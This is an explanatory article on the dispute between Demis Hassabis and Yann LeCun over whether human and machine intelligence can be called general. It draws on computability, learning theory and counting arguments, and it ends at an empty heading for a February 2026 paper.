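# Hassabis's distinction between general and universal intelligence

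## The exchange of December 2025 and the ideas it draws on

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed the distinction between general and universal intelligence on 22 December 2025 in a post on the social network X. It concerns what "general" means in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the usual name for an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Hassabis was answering Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with something stronger, which he called universal intelligence.

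Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the capacity of one system to learn any computable task, given enough time, memory and data. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter used "universal intelligence" as a technical term for a score of how well an agent does across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. Hassabis seems to have used the term more loosely, to mean doing as well as possible at every task, for which "universal competence" is a clearer name. LeCun calls people "specialized", meaning that they are suited to some tasks at the expense of others.

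### The posts and the people

LeCun made the claim on The Information Bottleneck, a machine-learning podcast hosted by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush. The episode list accompanying the podcast's *Privacy in the Age of Agents with Niloofar Mireshghallah* dates his interview to 15 December 2025. He called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and people's apparent generality an illusion, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He also called forecasts of AGI within a year or two delusional. AGI timelines were under discussion at DeepMind, where Legg had just said on the company's podcast that a "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028.

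A clip of the interview circulated on X from 16 December, and Hassabis answered on the 22nd. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and that brains are extremely general, because in principle they can learn anything computable. He said the same of foundation models, the large AI models that learn from broad data and serve many tasks. LeCun replied the same day that human-level intelligence should not be called "general", because people are specialized. Elon Musk, founder of the rival AI company xAI, then took Hassabis's side. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, his post read only "Demis is right", which gave Hassabis publicity but no supporting argument.

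LeCun returned to the matter in February 2026 with three co-authors, including his podcast host Shwartz-Ziv, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They name Hassabis and Musk as critics and deny having confused the two terms. They argue that people have neither general nor universal intelligence. Hassabis's objection therefore depends on people having general intelligence, as well as on his distinction being correct.

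Both men have since changed jobs. Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). According to the staff messages in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind day to day.

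LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the exchange, though the exact date of his departure is unclear. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, says he left in November 2025, but The Decoder, reporting the exchange with Hassabis, still called him Meta's "outgoing AI researcher". His new company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), builds "world models", systems meant to predict what will happen next in the world and what an action will cause. In July, Dina (2026) covered his case for the company in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In October, Forlini (2026) asked him about his plans for it in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

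The two disagreed less about the AI systems of the time than their posts might suggest. Kahn reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called existing systems "nowhere near" AGI and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. LeCun went further and said that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence. Hassabis has since become more confident, and wrote in his August message to staff that AGI felt close at hand.

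Hassabis has continued to define AGI by reference to the human mind. At Davos he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. In September Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, gives the institute's definition in nearly the same terms, as all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. LeCun objects that the human mind is a poor measure of generality.

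### What a machine can compute

Hassabis said he meant generality "in the Turing Machine sense". A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that follows a finite list of rules. Its memory is a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the rule for the current state and the contents of the square under the head determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next.

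Three rules are enough to add 1 to a binary number. The head starts on the rightmost digit.

- If the square holds 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
- If the square holds 0, write 1 and stop.
- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s, changes the next digit from 0 to 1, and stops. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve.

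A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input and then stops. Adding 1, multiplying two numbers and putting a list of names in order are all computable. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, so it also covers many functions that nobody will ever compute. For example, finding the best move in any chess position is computable because the rules allow only finitely many positions and a machine could in principle work through all of them, although no computer that anyone could build would finish.

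Some problems are not computable. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose that some program H always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it runs for ever if H answers "stops" and stops if H answers "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Even a system that could learn "anything computable" would therefore have problems it could never solve.

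A system is Turing complete if, given unlimited memory and time, it can run any program that a Turing machine can run. Turing showed that a single fixed machine can do this by reading a description of another machine from its tape and imitating it step by step. Python is Turing complete, but a four-function pocket calculator is not, because it cannot repeat a step until some condition holds. No physical object is strictly Turing complete, since every laptop and every brain has limited memory. Hassabis therefore called brains and foundation models "approximate" Turing machines. Goldfeder and colleagues think it is far from obvious that brains are even approximate Turing machines.

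Hassabis's claim is about learning, whereas Turing completeness is about running programs. A laptop can run a program that translates Finnish once somebody has written and installed it, but this doesn't mean the laptop could learn Finnish from Finnish newspapers. Turing completeness alone does not determine whether a system can find the right program from examples.

The terms are also easy to confuse. Computer scientists call a machine that can imitate every other machine a *universal* Turing machine, so Hassabis explained "general" using a property that textbooks call "universal". That property has no direct connection with Legg and Hutter's score or with being good at every task.

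### What a learner has to assume

LeCun's side of the dispute relies on counting. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the "space of possible functions is unimaginably vast" and that people can represent only a vanishing fraction of it. The simplest functions to count are Boolean functions, which assign 0 or 1 to every possible string of input bits of a fixed length. Three bits form 2^3 = 8 strings, from 000 to 111. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each string, so there are 2^8 = 256 Boolean functions of three bits.

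For n bits, the number of possible functions is 2^(2^n). Four bits allow 65,536 functions, five allow more than four billion, and ten allow about 10^308, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Each of these functions is computable, because a machine could store every input with its output and look up the answer. Hassabis's test therefore rules out none of them. But for 300-bit inputs, the table would have more rows than the universe has atoms. The computability and counting arguments can both be sound and still seem to contradict each other, because only the counting argument assumes limited memory.

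A learner sees only some rows of a function's list and has to guess the rest. In the table below, the learner has seen five of the eight rows for a function of three bits, and two simple rules fit all five.

| Input | Output the learner has seen | Rule A: at least two of the bits are 1 | Rule B: the middle bit is 1 and so is a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
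| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | – | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | – | 1 | 1 |

Rules A and B disagree on the input 101, where A gives 1 and B gives 0. The five known rows don't favour either answer. Eight functions fit those rows, one for each way of filling the three gaps, and four of them give 1 for 101. A learner that makes a prediction here must prefer one answer for some reason other than the data. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some predictions to others when the data fit both. For example, a learner that favours rules that only count the 1s will predict 1, while one that favours rules about neighbouring bits will predict 0.

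Which bias is better depends on the target distribution, which is the range of tasks a learner will face and how often each occurs. If Rule A is the true rule in nine out of ten problems like the one in the table, and Rule B in the tenth, the bias towards counting gives the right answer for 101 nine times in ten and the bias towards neighbours once in ten. If the proportions were swapped, the bias towards neighbours would do better. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that all learners do equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight.

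Hassabis granted in his post that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree around its target distribution, and Goldfeder and colleagues likewise write that better performance requires assumptions about that distribution. The two sides disagree about how much this limits a system's generality. A learner can closely fit the tasks that arise in a human life or a human civilization and still have enormous range if those are the tasks that matter, but the same learner covers almost nothing if it is measured against every possible function.

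Kolmogorov complexity helps describe those uncovered functions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million digits that repeats 01 throughout has very low complexity, because the instruction "print 01 five hundred thousand times" produces it. If the string instead records a million tosses of a fair coin as 0s and 1s, the shortest program will almost certainly be about as long as the string itself. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

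Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, and each program produces at most one string. Therefore, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

The same count applies to Boolean functions, because the output column of a function is itself a string. Rule A's column, read from top to bottom, is 00010111. A function of 20 bits has a column of 1,048,576 entries. "Give 1 if more than half of the bits are 1" describes one such column in a single line. Nearly all the others have no description much shorter than the column itself, so learning one of them requires seeing practically every row. The great majority of functions in LeCun's vast space are like these, with no pattern for any learner, human or artificial, to find.

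Hassabis and LeCun agree that no finite system does best at everything, and Hassabis never said that people do. They still disagree about whether "general" can mean something less than "good at everything" and still be true of people.

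## Hassabis's case that the brain is general but not universal

Hassabis thinks a system can be general without being good at everything, and that the human brain is an example. He made this case in a short post, most of which The Decoder quotes, and has argued parts of it at greater length in interviews before and since. The interviews are useful because in the post he skipped several steps and never defined "universal".

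### The claims in the post

Hassabis opens by claiming that brains are the most complex phenomena we know of in the universe and are "in fact extremely general". Complexity alone isn't evidence of generality, since a hurricane is complex but doesn't learn, so his claim that brains are general depends on the rest of the post.

He then conceded that the no-free-lunch theorems imply that any finite system must specialize somewhat. For example, a brain that develops among faces, speech and solid objects will learn some things more easily than others. In a longer interview, Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), he explained that a finite system has limited time, memory and information, so nobody could optimize it for every task at once. He denies that this stops brains from being general.

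Hassabis wrote that generality lies in the architecture, which "is capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". The claim is about what a system could learn, not what it can already do. A newborn baby can't play chess or speak Finnish, but on his account her brain is as general as a grandmaster's, because its architecture would let her learn both. Failure at a task doesn't count against generality if more time, memory or data would fix it. This makes the claim hard to test, since a defender can blame almost any failure on a shortage of one of the three. Only a computable task that people could not learn with unlimited time, notes and teaching would refute it, and nobody can run that experiment.

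Hassabis thinks that brains have such an architecture because they are approximate Turing machines. Taken literally, this reason is too weak, because the three-rule machine that adds 1 to a number is also a Turing machine and can't learn anything. He presumably means a universal Turing machine. In July 2025, he described brains as approximately "general Turing machines" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), which supports this interpretation.

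People with pencil and paper come close to being universal machines. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating by hand, and anyone patient enough can follow the rules of any Turing machine, though the supply of paper limits their memory. In the Hassabis and Manyika interview, Hassabis appealed to such aids when he said that the brain could learn "almost anything", especially because people can build tools and machines to help them gain knowledge. Tools make the claim more plausible, but it then applies to brains with notebooks, libraries and computers, not to the brain alone. Whether an approximate Turing machine can learn everything computable is a separate question.

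Turing completeness doesn't come in degrees, so it doesn't justify the word "extremely." Memory limits aside, the Commodore Amiga on which Hassabis learned to program is as Turing complete as a brain. To show that brains are unusually general, he needed evidence of how much they learn in practice, which he took from history.

LeCun had used chess as evidence that people are specialized. They can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves, so machines beat them easily. Hassabis replied that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with the rest of modern civilization, "from science to 747s". He found it incredible what the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen and other people can do with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, although Carlsen may not play perfectly, since he has finite memory and limited time for each move.

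Hassabis argues that evolution produced abilities that reach well beyond the tasks they were selected for. Natural selection could fit the brain only to problems that people's ancestors faced. None of them designed aircraft, so the brain can't contain an adaptation for designing aircraft, yet people design them.

Chess is rather weak evidence that the brain is general, because people invented it for other people to play and kept a game whose rules a child can learn. A list of human inventions also leaves out whatever people were unable to invent. The 747 is better evidence, because an aircraft has to fly whether or not the physics of flight comes naturally to human minds. But no single brain could have designed one. Thousands of engineers did it using centuries of written physics, so the 747 is better evidence that brains with tools are general than that a brain on its own is.

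### What "universal" could mean

Universal competence, meaning doing as well as possible at every task, fits the post best, because Hassabis's explanation of why Carlsen falls short of perfect play would be pointless unless somebody had treated perfect play as the standard. Hassabis used the same standard in the Hassabis and Manyika interview when he said that no practical system can be "optimized for every possible task simultaneously". On this interpretation, he objects that LeCun noticed how far people fall short of the best possible chess and concluded that they lack general intelligence, when he had shown only that they lack universal competence.

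Hassabis might instead have meant what Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence, a score for an agent's performance across all computable environments. He very probably knew their term, since he founded DeepMind with Legg, but his post doesn't fit that meaning well. Every agent has such a score, so a person would have some amount of universal intelligence, while Hassabis treats it as something people don't have. He also doesn't mention scores or environments in the post.

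"Universal" could also mean learning every task with equal ease. This would fit Hassabis's concession about specialization, since a specialized learner finds some tasks easier than others, but he was describing an ideal that finite systems can't reach, and a very crude system can learn every task with equal ease. For example, a learner could record every input and output it sees and guess at random about the rest. To master a Boolean function, it would have to see every row of the function's table, whether the outputs followed a simple rule or were chosen by coin toss. All functions would be equally hard for it because it never uses patterns. A person could learn the simple rule from far fewer rows and would do no worse on the coin tosses, so equal ease isn't worth having.

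Hassabis can't mean "universal" in the textbook sense, because he uses the Turing machine to describe a general architecture, and the two ideas are close. If he did mean that, his accusation that LeCun confuses general with universal intelligence would make little sense. The awkward wording doesn't undermine his argument, but contrasting the capacity to learn any task with the ability to do every task as well as possible would have been clearer.

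### Deutsch's "universal explainers"

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, uses "universal" for something close to what Hassabis calls "general". In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could understand.

Deutsch's argument also starts from Turing. However advanced an alien or a machine might be, its thinking is a physical process, and a universal computer can in principle carry out the same computation. So can a human brain with enough external memory. The alien's advantages would therefore be in speed and memory, and people could make up for those with computers and other tools. He thinks that believing some explanations are beyond human reach amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he rejects as belief in the supernatural.

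Deutsch's argument gives Hassabis an answer to the worry that human brains might have a built-in limit, but it has a gap similar to the one in Hassabis's own argument. Deutsch has to show that being able to compute something leads to understanding it, much as Hassabis has to show that being able to compute something leads to learning it. A person could work through an alien's reasoning by hand, one step at a time, and have no idea what it was about. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages.

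Deutsch and Hassabis disagree about whether universality comes in degrees and whether knowledge comes from data. Deutsch thinks universality arrives in a jump, so a system either is a universal explainer or isn't, and "extremely general" would be an odd description of one. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he also thinks people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticizing the guesses, not by extracting it from data. In his view, a universal computer becomes a universal explainer only when it runs a program that can create explanations in this way. Turing completeness would therefore not be enough for him to put foundation models in the same class as brains, as Hassabis did in his post.

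### The human mind as the measure of AGI

At the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026, Hassabis said he had always defined AGI as a system with all of people's cognitive capabilities (IISc, *FIRESIDE CHAT*, 2026). He uses people as the measure because the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

If the brain is general, then general intelligence already exists, so neither physics nor the no-free-lunch theorems can rule it out. But this argument works only for someone who already agrees that the brain is general, and LeCun doesn't. Defining AGI by the human mind won't persuade him either, because he objects to people using "general intelligence" as a name for human-level intelligence. Hassabis therefore needs a separate reason to call the brain general, which his arguments about Turing machines and invention must provide.

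The definition also sets a different test from the one in the post. In the post, Hassabis counted both brains and foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which makes the models' architecture general already. Yet in the IISc conversation he said that existing systems were not AGI, because they lacked true creativity, continual learning and long-term planning. They could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get fairly simple problems wrong when someone posed them in a certain way. In April, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), he listed memory among the remaining obstacles.

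Hassabis is consistent if "general" in the post describes what an architecture could learn, while "general" in "AGI" describes what a finished system can do. A newborn has the potential but not yet the abilities, and the same might be true of a foundation model. This reading also explains how he could tell Manyika that a few more breakthroughs might be needed. If the architecture can already learn anything computable given unlimited resources, the breakthroughs would make that learning feasible with limited resources.

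Legg uses a finer scale with three levels, which he described in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. A minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. A full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence goes beyond that. Hassabis's definition matches full AGI. Since Legg leaves room above that level, he can't use "general" to mean "as good as possible at everything". Hassabis was pointing out the same difference to LeCun.

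Constantin reported that Legg, Hassabis and Manyika, in their September 2026 launch essay for the DeepMind Institute, acknowledged that AI systems still failed at some basic tasks but expected this to change soon. Legg also told the Financial Times that it was too early to say that AGI had arrived. Hassabis's forecast has changed much more than his definition. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins.

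### Why nature might be learnable

The phrase "given enough time" weakens the Turing-machine argument, because enough time could be longer than the age of the universe. The argument would be stronger if, as Hassabis separately conjectured in his Nobel lecture, a learning algorithm on a non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.

Hassabis argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that natural things have been through some kind of selection. Living things have evolved, weather has worn down mountains, and planets have settled into orbits that last. He calls this "survival of the stablest". In his view, whatever survives has structure, and a system that learns this structure can search only the few plausible possibilities.

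Proteins are his main example. In the Hassabis and Manyika interview, he said that an average protein could fold into roughly 10^300 shapes, far too many for any computer to check, yet proteins in the body fold within milliseconds. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, and could then predict the shape of an unfamiliar protein in seconds. The board game Go has about 10^170 possible positions. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, learned which moves were plausible and searched only among those. In both cases the heavy computation happened during training, so each later search needed little.

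Hassabis allows for exceptions. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different results, may be hard to model. Factoring a very large number may also be hard, if numbers have no pattern to guide the search. Factoring falls under "anything computable", since a machine can try every possible divisor, but a system may not be able to learn to do it efficiently. The conjecture therefore covers fewer problems than the Turing-machine argument, which allows unlimited time and memory, because it includes only problems that can be solved with a practical amount of computation.

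The conjecture gives Hassabis his best reply to LeCun's counting argument. Nearly all possible functions have no pattern, but if few of these patternless functions occur in nature, a learner that can handle only patterned ones misses little that anyone would want to learn.

The evidence for the conjecture is much narrower than the conjecture itself. AlphaFold and AlphaGo each learned one kind of task, so they show that learning works on proteins and on Go, a game people invented, but not that a single system could learn everything in nature. Hassabis told Manyika that his team looks for problems with a huge space of possibilities, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or a good simulator, so its successes are weak evidence about other problems. A system can also last a long time without being predictable. Saturn's moon Hyperion has a stable orbit but tumbles chaotically, so astronomers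 can't predict far ahead which way it will face.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis has also proposed a test for AGI, known as the Einstein test. Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew before a certain date, then see whether it could make Einstein's discoveries itself. The details have varied, and *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives another version.

| Source | Cut-off for the training data | What the AI would have to discover |
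|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast | 1900 | Special and general relativity |
| Hassabis and Manyika | 1910 | General relativity |
| IISc | 1911 | General relativity |
| 程 | Before 1901 | Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity and E = mc² |

The cut-off date makes a large difference. Unlike an AI with a cut-off of 1900, one with a cut-off of 1910 would start with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. It would also have his 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable within a small region, from which he developed general relativity.

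The test is meant to separate invention from recall by keeping the answer out of the training data. It would be difficult to run fairly, because researchers would have to exclude later texts and could give the answer away by asking the right question, such as what a person in a falling lift would feel. Hassabis considers finding the right question the hardest part of science. In the version 程 describes, the AI gets no outside hints.

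Hassabis wouldn't rely on this test alone. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he suggested testing a system on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred leading experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. He also wanted to see whether an AI could invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. Five months later, he applied much the same standard to people when he cited the invention of chess as evidence that they are general.

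Hassabis judges generality by the brain architecture that people share, so he can call human intelligence general even though almost everybody would fail the Einstein test. He told Manyika that the achievements of history's great artists, scientists and philosophers all came from this same architecture, and that a fully general AI would have to match everything it can do. One Einstein is then enough to show what a human brain is capable of. On Hassabis's view, an AI that passed the test would be no less general if it lost at chess to a phone program, as Einstein surely would have.

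## LeCun's case that human intelligence is specialized

Hassabis judges the brain by what people have done with it. LeCun thinks this sort of evidence always overstates human ability, because people can only list achievements and problems they can conceive of. He considers all possible problems, including those no one has ever thought of, and concludes that the human mind can handle only a tiny fraction of them.

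### The illusion of generality

On the podcast, LeCun first objected to the term "general intelligence". In remarks that The Decoder quotes, he said people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which assumes that human intelligence is general. He thinks it only seems general to people because they can at least grasp every problem they can think of, and they never notice the problems they cannot conceive of.

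Hassabis's list of human inventions has the same weakness as a test of a library's completeness that uses only the titles in the library's own catalogue. The library would get a perfect score however many books it lacked.

A perfect score on such a test doesn't show that anything is missing either. LeCun can't name a problem that people are unable to conceive of, because he would have to conceive of it to name it. His concrete examples are therefore problems that people understand well but are bad at solving, such as chess.

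He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers were doing calculus decades ago, he said, but robots still can't do what any cat can. People easily recognize a face, which takes a great deal of computation, but struggle with long division, which takes very little. If the human mind were equally suited to every task, the difficulty of a task would be roughly proportional to the computation it takes. Human sight and movement are the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while division is too recent for evolution to have made people better at it.

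Moravec's paradox is good evidence that people learn some things more easily than others. It is weaker evidence against Hassabis, because he accepts that this is true of every finite system, and because most people still learn things that come less easily, such as long division.

### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun had made the same case six years earlier on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*, 2019). He already disliked the term AGI because it implies that human intelligence is general, when it is "very, very specialized". When Fridman asked why it feels general, LeCun answered with a thought experiment about the eye.

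About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently joins each fibre on the eye's side to a randomly chosen fibre on the brain's side. LeCun said there was "no way in hell" that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, would learn to see as well as it normally does, even if the operation took place in infancy.

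LeCun's reason is that neurons in the cortex connect mainly to their neighbours. Signals from neighbouring points in a scene normally reach neighbouring neurons, so the cortex can find an edge by comparing signals that arrive close together. After the operation, signals from two adjacent points would arrive far apart, at neurons that are not directly connected.

The device wouldn't destroy any information. It would be like cutting every photograph into a million squares and reassembling them in the same wrong order. A computer could work out the right order by checking which squares tend to have similar brightness, because neighbouring squares usually do. A simple neural network that connects every input to every unit in its first layer would learn just as well from the scrambled pictures as from the originals, since nothing in its design depends on which inputs are neighbours. Convolutional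 networks, which LeCun pioneered, rely on neighbouring inputs being related, so they would lose their advantage on scrambled pictures, and LeCun thinks the brain would too.

Scrambled vision is LeCun's best example because the task has a pattern. Listing where every fibre goes takes about 18.5 million bits, or a little over two megabytes, so the scrambled task is only slightly more complicated to describe than ordinary sight. A suitable machine could learn it. If the human cortex can't learn it well, the reason is how the brain is built.

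The example is limited because no surgeon has performed the operation, so LeCun was only predicting its result. He also predicted poorer sight, which could still leave the patient able to see something. A patient with a computer could have it unscramble the signals, and Hassabis counts such tools as part of what makes people general. When Fridman suggested that the brain was still impressive even if it didn't generalize perfectly, LeCun replied that it was "not even close".

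LeCun's position hardly changed in the following years. In February 2025 he told an audience in Paris that human intelligence is "quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore "kind of a misnomer", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He said Meta preferred the name Advanced Machine Intelligence, which he later used for his company.

### The reply of 22 December

LeCun's reply to Hassabis was milder than his comments on the podcast. He called their disagreement "largely one of vocabulary" and repeated his objection to using "general" to mean "human-level". He accepted much of Hassabis's argument about Turing machines, writing that a properly trained human brain with an endless supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing complete. But he added that such a brain is hopelessly inefficient on the vast majority of computational problems, so it does badly whenever time and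 memory are limited, as in chess.

A clerk who carries out one step of a program every second, without sleeping, needs almost 32 years to finish a billion steps, which a phone finishes in about a second. The clerk can compute everything that the phone can, but so inefficiently that a weather forecast would come too late to be useful.

LeCun offered an analogy from his own field. A neural network with only two layers can in theory approximate any function as closely as anyone likes, but for nearly every interesting function it would need an impossibly large number of units, so engineers use networks with many layers. The same effect can be calculated exactly for logic circuits. Suppose a circuit must determine whether the number of 1s among 30 input bits is odd. A circuit with one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate needs 2^29 AND gates, more than half a billion, one for each pattern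 with an odd number of 1s. A deeper circuit can take the bits one at a time and track whether the count so far is odd or even, which requires only 29 small steps.

For LeCun, whether a system is general depends on what it can do with the resources it has, not just on what it could do in principle. Hassabis defines generality by what a system could do "given enough time and memory", so the two men could agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether to call it general. To that extent, LeCun is right that the dispute is about vocabulary. But he also argued that humans can solve such a small share of all possible problems that calling their intelligence "general" would be absurd.

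### Counting what a brain could represent

LeCun assumed for simplicity that each of the million fibres in one optic nerve is either active or inactive at any moment, so the brain receives a string of a million bits. He then considered very simple visual tasks that require a yes or no answer for every possible string, such as deciding whether a cat is in view. Each such task is a Boolean function of a million bits.

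There are 2^1,000,000 possible strings, or about 10^301,030, and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. Listing one function's output for every string would take about 10^301,030 bits.

LeCun assumed that the brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each can be described in 32 bits. Describing the whole brain then takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, or 400 terabytes, so the brain can be in at most 2^(3.2×10^15) different states. Each state determines a yes-or-no answer to every input, which is one function, so the brain can represent at most that many functions.

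The brain's share is the second number divided by the first, or 2^(3.2 × 10^15 − 10^301,030). This is effectively 2^(−10^301,030), because 3.2 × 10^15 is negligible beside 10^301,030. LeCun had made the same argument, without the figures for the brain, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, when he said the visual cortex could compute only "a tiny, tiny, tiny" sliver of the functions.

LeCun's count includes every state a brain could reach through learning, as well as those behind its existing skills, so no amount of teaching could take an unaided brain beyond the limit.

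LeCun's estimates for the brain are rough, but better ones would not help Hassabis. For example, 32 bits may describe a synapse's strength but not which neuron it leads to. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, so recording the destination would take another 37 bits per synapse and roughly double the total. Each additional input bit doubles the list of answers a system must store, so doubling the storage only lets it cover inputs one bit longer.

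### What the count leaves out

The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to everything else. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could hold about 10^120 bits, including any that gravity might store. The table gives the longest input for which each of several systems could store an arbitrary Boolean function.

| System | Storage in bits | Longest input it could fully cover |
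|---|---|---|
| One brain, on LeCun's figures | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 bits |
| The brains of all eight billion people | about 2.6 × 10^25 | 84 bits |
| The observable universe, on Lloyd's estimate | 10^120 | 398 bits |
| What LeCun's example would require | about 10^301,030 | 1,000,000 bits |

A picture made of 20 rows of 20 black or white squares contains 400 bits. A computer built from the entire observable universe couldn't represent most yes-or-no questions about such pictures. By LeCun's standard, that computer is ridiculously specialized, and so are a brain, a thermostat and every AI anyone will ever build. The count therefore supports a claim Hassabis had already accepted, that finite systems can't cover everything, but it doesn't show that people are more specialized than anything else.

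The calculation also doesn't rank systems sensibly. The only fact about the brain it uses is its storage capacity, so a rack of hard drives holding 500 terabytes ranks above a person. LeCun remarked in 2019 that people are "only slightly more general", presumably than other animals or machines. This may be true, but he would need some other measure to show it, such as how many useful tasks each can learn and how fast.

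Most of the functions in the count also differ only on inputs that nobody will ever see. A person who saw ten new images a second, day and night for 80 years, would see about 25 billion of the 10^301,030 possible images. Recording a yes or no for each one seen would take about three gigabytes, and by LeCun's figures the brain can store more than a hundred thousand times as much. If the count includes only the inputs that a person actually meets, it no longer rules out any visual task of this kind. Real memory is much worse than these figures imply, but that is because of how memory works, which LeCun's count leaves out.

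Finally, almost all of the functions have no pattern, so the only way to specify one is to list its answers, and that list wouldn't fit in the universe. Nobody could set such a function as a task or check whether a learner had mastered it. People's inability to learn these functions therefore seems a weak reason to call them specialized.

### Entropy and the limits of human understanding

LeCun answered the last objection in the same reply. He agreed that most of the functions look completely random to people and are too complicated for them to fathom, and he took this as evidence that human intelligence is specialized. He cited Einstein's remark that the most incomprehensible thing about the world is that it is comprehensible. On LeCun's view, people understand a small part of the world and ignore the rest, which they call entropy and which contains most of the information in the universe.

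LeCun had explained the idea to Fridman with the example of a gas in a closed container. A physicist describes the gas with a few numbers, such as its pressure, volume and temperature. A complete description would give the position and momentum of every molecule, which takes far more information. The entropy of the gas measures the information missing from the short description, and people experience the energy of that unseen motion as heat. He suggested that the molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that people "are just not wired to perceive".

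That suggestion differs from the conclusion of his count. If some other mind could find structure in the motion, then people have a real blind spot, and their feeling of generality is an illusion, as LeCun claims. But if the motion has no structure, people are missing nothing, and an alien or a superintelligent machine would do no better. The count shows that patternless functions vastly outnumber the others, but LeCun's argument depends on how many functions have patterns that people miss, which the count doesn't measure.

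Physics has examples of hidden structure. When a gas spreads from one half of a box to fill the whole box, its molecules look thoroughly mixed, but if someone could reverse every molecule's velocity, the gas would collect in the original half again. The molecules' motions still depend on where they started, though no thermometer or pressure gauge can detect this. In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn demonstrated a comparable effect with atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. Their spins fell out of step until the signal disappeared, and a well-timed pulse of radio waves brought it back.

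Such cases show that, as LeCun says, something can look like pure disorder to human senses and still have a pattern. But they also support Hassabis, because people discovered the pattern using mathematics and laboratory equipment, which is how he expects a general mind to overcome the limits of its senses.

LeCun also told Fridman that people think they are general because they are "general of all the things that we can apprehend". He therefore accepts that people have a kind of generality within the part of the world they can understand, which brings him closer to Hassabis than he usually sounds. They disagree about how much lies outside that part and whether any of it is worth knowing.

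### The paper of February 2026

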